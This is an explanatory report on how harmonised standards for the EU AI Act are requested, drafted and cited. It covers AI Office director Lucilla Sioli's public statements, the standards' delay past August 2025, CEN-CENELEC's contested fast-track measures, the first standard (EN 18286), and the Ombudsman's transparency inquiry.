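# Lucilla Sioli on harmonised standards for the EU AI Act and their delays

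## What harmonised standards do under the AI Act, and Sioli's role

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices, imposes almost no duties on most AI systems, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers as examples. Annex I lists the product safety laws. Under Article 113 as adopted, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems, but the EU later postponed both dates.

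The Act specifies what a high-risk system must achieve but rarely how. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) uses the example of Article 9, which requires a provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". A technical standard could specify who makes that judgement, when the provider should consult the people affected, and which hazards a competent practitioner ought to know. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI experts can produce comparable numbers, because the field is too varied and has too little experience to draw on. They expect the AI standards to describe procedures, which competent people then have to carry out well.

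This division of labour dates from 1985, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who had questioned the Commission in September 2025 about the openness of AI standard-setting. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", and European standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. For AI, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the AI standards.

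### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission names the topics, the legal provisions to cover and a delivery date. The standards bodies can refuse the request, but according to Pouget and colleagues, they usually accept it, even when they doubt they can meet the date.

Working groups in JTC 21 then write the drafts. National standards bodies appoint the experts, CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and a draft moves on only when the experts reach consensus. The experts may borrow from international standards that fit the Act, but fewer fit than one might expect. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because "risk" has a different meaning in each. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*,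 a brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies gather comments in their countries, submit them and vote on the draft. The working group must then resolve the comments, which can be the hardest part, since one country may want a clause tightened and another may want it loosened. If the experts simply reject a comment, the country that made it may vote no later. If the response is very hostile, they may have to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry. They can also drop the disputed material, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

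Next the national bodies hold a formal vote, in which they can accept or reject the text but propose only minor edits. If they accept it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which still has no special legal effect. The Commission then assesses whether the text meets the Act's requirements and the terms of the request. It has hired outside consultants to do this for many product laws, but decided to use its own staff for the AI Act. They work from a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. For example, the clauses should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

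Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that market surveillance authorities and courts must presume that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. In its FAQ on AI standards, the European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, and an annex to each standard, Annex Z, has to map the standard's clauses to the Act. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

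The Act leaves much to the committee, so its membership matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission holds no official statistics of its own and the label "independent" does not show who a consultant's clients are, which the campaign group wanted disclosed, among other things.

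### The request of May 2023

The Commission adopted its request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. iTeh's online catalogue entry, *M/593*, gives the number standards bodies use for the request. The law firm CMS, in *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, gave the delivery date as 30 April 2025 and warned at the time that it might be hard to meet, since most standards take three to four years. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) quotes the original text, which set 30 April 2025 as the deadline for CEN and CENELEC's final report and 28 February 2026 as the request's expiry date.

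The Commission adopted a new standardisation request in June 2025, partly because the 2023 request was based on a proposal that the legislators had since changed, and partly because the work was late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) refers to the new request as "Amendment M/613", but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals and replaces the 2023 decision. The new delivery date was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission signed. That date was already in the January draft, and the Commission did not change it when adoption was delayed until the summer. A JTC 21 presentation circulated in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2026, but the decision sets it in August 2025.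 The decision expires on 28 February 2027.

The ten areas stayed the same throughout. Each corresponds to a provision of the Act:

- risk management (Article 9)
- governance and quality of datasets (Article 10)
- record-keeping through logs (Article 12)
- transparency and information for the organisations that use a system (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy (Article 15(3))
- robustness (Article 15(4))
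- cybersecurity (Article 15(5))
- quality management, including monitoring after sale (Article 17)
- conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before sale (Article 43)

Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no standard of its own. The Commission expects the other standards, especially the one on quality management, to cover it. The decision ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, so the presumption, as described there, does not cover the decision's last two areas.

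The request also requires the standards to include, where applicable, test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. They must treat "accuracy" as a system's ability to do the task its makers designed it for, which is broader than a statistical score. In the January 2025 draft, the Commission acknowledged that nobody had yet written detailed, verifiable specifications, modelled on product safety law, for managing risks to fundamental rights.

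### Four instruments compared

Harmonised standards are one of four kinds of document that can explain how to comply with the Act. The table follows the text of the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind? | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | No | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited the standard and as far as the standard reaches |
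| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission, through an implementing act | In part: a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution | The same presumption of conformity |
| Commission guidelines (Article 96) | The Commission | No | No presumption; a view of how the Commission reads the Act |
| Code of practice (Article 56 for general-purpose AI models) | Outside experts and other participants, under the AI Office | No | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |

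Standards are voluntary both before and after citation. A provider may instead interpret the law itself, using any handbook or legal opinion it likes, but it must then show that its solution is good enough. Under Article 43(1), a provider of a biometric system in Annex III may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside assessment body. Although cited standards are voluntary, the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of such standards, which companies normally have to buy.

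Common specifications are the Commission's fallback. Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt them when, among other cases, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver inadequate standards, provided that it has cited no suitable standard and expects none within a reasonable time. Under Article 41(3), common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission's FAQ calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is correct as a comparison with codes of practice, the point of that passage, but too broad as a statement of the law.

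Guidelines give companies less assurance than harmonised standards. The Commission has issued guidelines on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system, and a company that follows them knows that it agrees with the Commission's reading. But they do not bind the national authorities, which do most of the enforcement of the high-risk rules, or the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

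Codes of practice are voluntary, like harmonised standards, but the code for general-purpose AI models covers different duties. These are set out in Articles 53 and 55 and include documenting the model, respecting copyright and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. The JRC points out that the 2023 request leaves these duties out. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model, the model's developer can use the code to show that it meets its own duties. The company selling the tool has to meet the high-risk requirements, and signing the code would not help it do so. It needs the harmonised standards, which the JRC says should also work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.

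### Lucilla Sioli and the AI Office

Lucilla Sioli is an economist who has been an EU official since 1997. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that she would lead its new AI Office (Kroet, 2024, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, Euronews). The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, where she had been Director for AI and Digital Industry. That job covered policy on AI and semiconductors, including the AI Act and the Chips Act, according to a conference biography, *Lucilla Sioli*. IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from an EU health research partnership, lists her responsibilities at the AI Office as the European AI strategy, research, international cooperation and the implementation of the Act. Kilian Gross became head of the office's regulatory unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI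 Office* (2024). AI Week's *Lucilla Sioli*, a speaker page, calls her the office's director but is undated, and whether she still held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

The AI Office can do a lot to influence the standards, though it does not write them. Its unit for regulation and compliance was the contact point for the draft of the second request. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven DG CONNECT officials, five of them from that unit, follow JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC reviewed every existing draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The office's staff will also do much of the final assessment, so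 the drafters have good reason to listen to them.

The office cannot dictate technical content or set the committee's timetable, which CEN and CENELEC plan themselves. Its director also does not sign the formal acts. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen signed the June 2025 request on the Commission's behalf, and citation in the Official Journal also requires a Commission decision. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gap in the meantime.

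## Sioli's statements and the Commission's case for guidance and codes

Lucilla Sioli has said little in public about the late standards. She described compliance with the AI Act in five talks and interviews between 2024 and 2026, but is on record about the delay in only one of them, from August 2025. She may have made other statements, but none are known from 2021 to 2023, when the Commission proposed the Act and first requested the standards. Other officials spoke about the timetable in the European Parliament: Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, in September 2025, and Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general of DG CONNECT, in January 2026.

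### Sioli's statements in order of date

Sioli's earliest statement appears to be a talk at Università Cattolica, the Italian university where she had studied, probably in 2024. She still held her earlier post at DG CONNECT. Berlucchi reports in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence* that she said high-risk applications such as recruitment tools and medical devices "must be certified before they are placed on the European market". That sounds like an outside inspection, but most providers of high-risk systems check their own product, as she later explained. Berlucchi does not report her mentioning standards.

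*View of AI from the European Commission*, which Sioli (2024) presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, described the Act as a source of "legal certainty to businesses" and covered the AI Office's part in enforcing it. She returned to ICML on 19 July 2025 for a workshop on technical AI governance. Her abstract for that talk, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, listed "Codes of Practice for regulatory guidance" next to a tender on AI safety and a network of evaluators. The abstract only outlines the talk, so she may have said more about standards on stage.

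Sioli addressed the delay on 28 August 2025, three days before CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards, in an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS senior fellow Laura Caroli asked her about rumours that the EU would delay or simplify the Act. In the transcript, *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Sioli describes the high-risk rules as "based on the use of standards". Before selling a high-risk system, a company has to show that it has dealt with matters such as data governance, human oversight and robustness. Sioli said that most companies make this assessment themselves and that the standards are meant to make it easier.

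CEN and CENELEC had until the end of August to report their progress to the Commission. The Commission would then judge whether companies could use the standards in time for the summer of 2026. Some companies doubted it and were asking for a postponement. Sioli neither supported nor opposed the request. She pointed out that the date was part of the law, so the Commission could only propose a change, which Parliament and the member states would have to accept. She expected the proposal "relatively soon".

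Sioli described the problem mildly. The June 2025 request made 31 August the date for delivering standards, but she described it as a date for reporting progress. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reports that CEN-CENELEC had said in the spring that the standards would be ready in 2026, so delivery by August was already out of the question. Sioli did not criticise the standards bodies or suggest that guidelines could stand in for the standards. The only remedy she discussed was a later deadline. The headline of The Stack's *EU to consider delay to AI Act's "high-risk" rules*, apparently a report on this interview, is fair if "consider" is taken literally, because she announced an assessment and no decision.

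Her colleagues' statements from the same months differ on whether postponement was possible. On 5 June Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told a meeting of EU ministers that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late, as quoted in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 4 July the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

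In September, after Sioli's interview, Volman told Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Euronews, 2025), which left room for a partial one. A day later, Virkkunen said she would like to keep the original timeline, according to the MLex news article *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Sioli's open answer proved a better guide than Regnier's denial, because the Commission proposed a postponement in November.

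Sioli spent more of the CSIS interview on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. She stressed that it was voluntary and that independent experts had written it, while the Commission and the member states had only endorsed it. More than 25 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do. She said the code is "like a checklist" for the AI Office, so checking signatories is simple, but the Office's staff will have to ask other companies more questions.

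Her next known statement on compliance came on 3 June 2026, at an IAPP conference in Dublin. Bracy (2026) reported in *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session* that she said the Commission was preparing guidelines and a code of practice to help companies understand and apply the Act. She also pointed to the AI Pact, which encourages organisations to start complying before they have to, and to the AI Act service desk, which helps companies with practical problems. The office can address recurring problems in later guidance. She said the Act "is very much about enabling adoption because people need to trust the technology".

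It is unclear which code Sioli meant. The code for general-purpose models had been out for almost a year, and a second code, on AI-generated content, was published a week after the talk, on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission. Later in her speech, Sioli mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws on a large scale, and said that the code "remains important" because it helps companies manage risks, probably referring to the code for general-purpose models. Neither code covers how to meet the high-risk requirements.

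Neither Bracy nor Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reports any remark by Sioli on the late standards. Casovan mentions her only in connection with digital infrastructure, talent and Europe's technological independence. Neither article is a transcript, so either could have omitted a passing remark. The audience was interested in the subject, as standards took up most of the discussion on another conference panel, which Casovan chaired, about the changes to the Act. Sioli's list of aids was the Commission's usual one. The Commission had named the same four in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI: the code, guidelines, the AI Pact and the service desk.

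The Commission wanted guidelines to serve as what could reasonably be called a stopgap while the standards were missing, though Sioli did not use that word. Other people at the Commission connected the guidelines to the delay. Sioli discussed the late standards in August 2025 without offering guidelines in their place. When she offered guidelines in Dublin, she did not mention the late standards, as far as the two articles show.

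### The Commission's case

Corporate Europe Observatory sent the European Commission written questions in December 2024. In its reply of 8 January, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission said of CEN and CENELEC that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" or for how they work. It could only review the drafts and then decide whether to endorse them. But it also described itself as "strongly involved" in the work, much more than usual.

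The campaign group had identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and classified more than half as corporate staff or consultants, with 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. In the same reply, the Commission said that more than 200 experts were registered and that it had no official figures on their backgrounds, but it acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. This is hard to reconcile with the later questionnaire that the Commission cited to the European Ombudsman, unless many of the "independents" in that survey work for industry or the membership had changed substantially in the meantime.

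The Ombudsman asked how the January reply fitted with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice referred to the European Commission's "detailed monitoring" of harmonised standards. The Commission responded that the quotation from its reply was incomplete. It accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the result. It said it had meant that the standards bodies are mainly responsible from when they accept a request until they deliver. On that reading, the delay falls in their part of the process. But the Commission chose the delivery dates, including one it set in June 2025 that was less than ten weeks away.

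In April 2025, Euronews asked Regnier whether the delay would cause companies problems. He said the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers can develop high-risk systems without them. If necessary, he said, the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers, but he did not say what these would be. He also conceded, according to Kroet's report, that standards would make compliance "much easier" and would play an essential role. He is right that the standards are legally voluntary, but that is little help to a small company without the lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act on its own.

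In May, in feedback for a plenary meeting of JTC 21, the Commission told the committee that it must take responsibility for its work, but recognised significant progress on several important drafts, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s AI standard setters told to step up, while progress is acknowledged*. This was consistent with the January reply. If the Commission does not write the standards, it can speed them up only by commenting, urging and setting dates.

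After CEN and CENELEC missed the August date, the Commission gave the standards more weight than Regnier had. In an FAQ, the European Commission calls them voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", since they set out what companies should do and what authorities should check. On 20 November 2025, an unnamed Commission official said there was "no plan B" for complying with the high-risk requirements. Bertuzzi (2025), in *There's no plan B over AI Act’s standards, EU Commission official says*, reports that the official was denying that the proposed postponement had slowed the drafters down. Two months later the Commission was preparing a substitute for the standards, but the official may have ruled one out so firmly because experts who expect a substitute have less reason to hurry.

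In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission had required any such substitute to be available by the time the legal duties applied. Guidelines should be quicker to produce than standards, because they need neither consensus among experts nor a national vote. But their content is difficult to write. To explain how a recruitment tool can meet Article 9, the Commission would have to address how much risk is acceptable and how to test for it, questions that JTC 21 also has to answer.

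### Late guidelines

The first set of guidelines was also late. Article 6(5) of the Act required the Commission to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. In September 2025 the AI Office told member states that it would split its guidance in two, according to *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025). One part would cover classification. The other would cover how the obligations apply, including to the different companies that contribute to one system, and only this part could partly substitute for a standard.

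The Commission missed its legal deadline in February for guidance on high-risk systems, the kind of document it had offered as help with the standards bodies' delay. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that Nikolay told Parliament's civil liberties committee on 26 January, a week before the deadline, that companies needed the guidance for legal certainty. She added that "these standards are not ready" and gave this as the reason the Commission had asked for more time in the Digital Omnibus.

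A draft appeared on 19 May 2026, fifteen weeks late. It consists of three documents, and the first is a short introduction to the principles of classification, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione UE pubblica le prime linee guida delle IA* (2026). Under the Act's original timetable, companies would have had less than eleven weeks between this draft and the start of the high-risk rules.

Companies did need help with classification. Sioli told CSIS that about 90 percent of the AI market is unregulated, whereas L'Indipendente, an Italian news site, describes the high-risk category as directly or indirectly touching a large part of today's digital products and services. A firm cannot sensibly budget for compliance if it is unsure whether its product is high-risk. But a firm that learns from the guidelines that its software for ranking job applicants is high-risk still does not know which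 accuracy tests to run, how to examine its training data for bias, or what a human supervisor must be able to do. The harmonised standards are supposed to specify these requirements. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission had adopted final classification guidelines by December 2026.

The fallback guidelines were a separate project and a closer substitute for the missing standards. In January 2026 the Commission was drafting them in case the standards were not ready by the 2027 deadline, according to CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. It is also unconfirmed whether the Commission finished or published them. They may have been part of a larger programme, since the AI Office planned several sets of guidelines for 2026, including one on the transparency duties in Article 50 (European Office of Cyprus, *Supporting the implementation of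 the AI Act with clear guidelines*). Until the text is available, nobody can judge whether it is detailed enough to build a product by. Even good guidelines would not give companies the presumption of conformity.

### Why general-purpose models have a code and no standards

Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to show compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems, and the Commission has not rushed to start on standards for general-purpose models. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission wanted to try out the code first and base later standards on that experience.

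There is a good argument for waiting. Standards take years, and committees that started in 2025 would have had to settle on methods for testing models that companies were replacing every few months. Experience with the code can show which of its measures work before anyone turns them into a standard. But waiting may leave model providers without legal certainty until at least 2030, and Bertuzzi adds that new technology or changes to the law could make the standards less relevant by the time they arrive.

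The code is nevertheless a better substitute for harmonised standards than the guidelines on high-risk systems are. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, so a company that follows the code knows how its regulator will check it. The Commission's guidelines usually don't give the maker of a high-risk system that assurance, because it answers to a national authority.

A member of the European Parliament has questioned whether the code is faithful to the Act, which requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date. The code seems to exempt them from this requirement in certain circumstances. The Commission replied that its role was limited to deciding whether the code as a whole was adequate. The member then complained to the Ombudsman, who asked the Commission for more clarity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for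 clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the complaint is right, a company could follow the code on this point and still break the law. A harmonised standard should carry less of this risk because of Annex Z and the Commission's assessment before citation.

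## Why the standards are late, and the attempt to speed them up

At the start of December 2026, companies could rely on one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC are not known to have published any of the others the Commission requested. Their target for the main ones was the fourth quarter of 2026, more than a year after the delivery date in the request.

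In April 2025 the two bodies told Euronews that "the work will extend into 2026", as Kroet reports in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. They expected editing, consultations, votes and the Commission's assessment to take up much of 2025 and, for some standards, part of 2026. Sven Stevenson, a senior official at the Dutch data protection authority, had warned in December 2024 that time was starting to run out.

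| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce that the work will run into 2026 |
| 31 August 2025 | The delivery date passes |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work and aim for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 23 October 2025 | Leaders of several standards projects protest |
| 30 October 2025 | The first public enquiry opens, on the quality management draft |
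| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote on that draft closes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish it as EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard, after citation in the Official Journal |

### Why the work took so long

The work is hardly late by the usual pace of standard-setting. EN 18286 appeared three years and two months after the request, within the range that CMS had called normal, and the Act was still a proposal for the first of those years. On this view, no committee could have met the Commission's deadline.

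The argument fits EN 18286 well. The other standards would have to appear by May 2027 to stay within the same range. CEN and CENELEC also chose to accept the request, almost two years after setting up JTC 21.

The request is very broad. It covers ten areas, from logs to human oversight, and the same standards have to serve makers of both exam-scoring software and medical devices. The standards also have to fit together, and JTC 21 has a "Technical Coherence Forum" for questions that cut across them. According to the European Commission, a single working group, on "Operational aspects", handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

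JTC 21 is also unusually large. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the standards community has seen. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he writes that it has hundreds of experts from 35 countries. About 200 people registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small firms and equality bodies, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

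A supplier and a consumer advocate can reasonably disagree about how much testing for bias is enough, and under a consensus rule either of them can hold up a draft. Smith adds that the experts also spent time arguing about working methods, participation rules and governance, so size alone does not explain the delay.

The need to protect fundamental rights made agreement harder still. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that protecting them through product safety law was a new challenge. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into the process with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. One such choice is how far a recruitment tool's error rates may differ between men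 and women. Engineers can measure the difference, but they have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable.

Existing international standards were of little help to the drafters. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management duty, so JTC 21 had to write its own standard.

Borrowing from ISO and IEC, the two global standards organisations, also adds delay, because a joint draft has to wait for their ballots. In the autumn of 2025, the quality management draft moved ahead of ISO/IEC 24970, a joint draft on logging. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the experts had already reached consensus on the logging text, but its ballot was still a few weeks off. The wait in this example is short compared with a delay of more than a year.

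Rights and the need for consensus probably account for more of the delay. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) says the drafts that CEN and CENELEC later fast-tracked deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, subjects on which consensus is proving particularly difficult. Quality management, which mostly concerns how a company organises its work, was finished first.

### The measures of October 2025

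The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee JTC 21, met jointly from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on two changes.

The first concerned six of the most delayed drafts. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group, made up of experts already active in the committee, to finish the texts. The group would then send each draft to the responsible working group "for information and final comments", as CEN-CENELEC put it, before the public enquiry.

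The second change let CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a separate formal vote if the national standards bodies approved it at the enquiry stage. JTC 21 would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites Article 11.2 of the CEN and CENELEC Internal Regulations as the basis for this.

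Together the changes remove much of the usual checking. The working groups may still comment on the six drafts, but they no longer decide the text. A national body that finds a serious fault during the enquiry can vote against the whole draft, or accept the fault for now and hope the next version corrects it.

The second change should save the most time, but it shifts part of the burden to the companies that use the standards. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and early revisions, so a firm that bases its compliance on the first version may soon have to redo that work. Publishing sooner also doesn't shorten the Commission's assessment, and the Commission may refuse to cite the standard if the unresolved comments point to real gaps.

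### The project leaders' protest

The people in charge of several of the standards objected within days. In a letter made public on 23 October, they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They said that handing the most delayed standards to what MLex called "handpicked experts" broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS reports that drafters also argued that the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

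CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the decision was "exceptional" and meant to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). This explains why they acted but not whether their rules allowed it. CMS says that they relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure, which is a fair response to complaints about the skipped vote if Article 11.2 permits skipping it. But the project leaders' main complaint was about the drafting group, and CEN-CENELEC's public notice cites no rule that provides for such a group.

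Both sides claimed to be defending good standards. CEN and CENELEC described a "duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency, and consensus", and stressed that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The project leaders held that a document needed consensus to be a standard, so they could not give it up to save a few months. The Commission wanted faster work and told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned by the delay" and had urged the two bodies to act.

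Groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms have reasons to want both broad participation and speed, since a small drafting group gives them fewer chances to influence a text and a slow process is expensive for them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties in standards work. EU operating grants for all their standards work, including AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, the consumer body, and €366,000 for ETUC, the trade union body. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted these organisations before deciding on the October measures, but do not say whether the organisations agreed.

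### The first standard, and the missing ones

The public enquiry on the draft quality management standard began on 30 October 2025, according to a copy of the Commission's standardisation page on Longterm Wiki. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026. The standard was out by 30 July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have begun to apply three days later.

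Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. Companies therefore could not claim a legal benefit for using even the first standard until more than ten weeks after the original August deadline.

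EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, whatever its sector. It specifies which processes a company should set up and maintain, including for risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The maker of a recruitment tool can use it to decide who reviews the training data and what records to keep. The maker still has to wait for the other standards for detailed tests of accuracy or bias.

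The legal benefit is also less certain than the citation suggests. Smith says the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but the European Commission did not extend the presumption that far in its June 2025 request. Whether the October 2026 decision does so is unconfirmed.

EN 18286 is not evidence that the October 2025 measures worked. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its enquiry when they announced the measures, so it was probably not one of the six delayed drafts. It also seems to have gone through the formal vote that the measures made optional, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote closed on 11 June.

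EN 18286 is a rough guide to how long the other standards might take. It took nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication, and almost a year to citation. At that pace, a draft would have had to enter its enquiry by the end of March 2026 to be published by the end of that year. Skipping the vote would shorten the process, though nobody can yet say by how much.

### The complaint about secrecy

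Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the public could see very little of the standard-setting process. In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that its digital department held no such documents.

By then the group had complained to the Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents accessible, and improve the balance of interests in the committee. The complaint came three months before the October measures, so it could not have covered the new drafting group.

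Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September and sent the Commission thirteen questions. She also asked to inspect the results of its interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. The answers describe a fairly closed system. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating bodies. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what unless the official minutes record it or the speaker agrees. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

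CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public, and pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels help people follow general progress but are of little use to someone who wants to know which companies pushed for a particular clause.

The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that the Court of Justice's ruling on disclosure covers only cited standards, because drafts and minutes are not part of EU law. It added that disclosing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise.

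The last point is a good reason not to ban experts with a commercial interest, but it hardly justifies keeping their employers secret, since publishing an affiliation excludes nobody. The Commission's only response to that demand was that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusion. But the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosing minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

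The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 cleared the Commission of maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the finished standards. But she stressed the importance of transparency and made several suggestions.

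Two days later her office published a news item on the outcome, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). In the news item, Anjinho asks the Commission to "ensure" that the standards bodies act, which is firmer than the summary of the decision, where she encourages it to use the means it has to "encourage" them to be more open.

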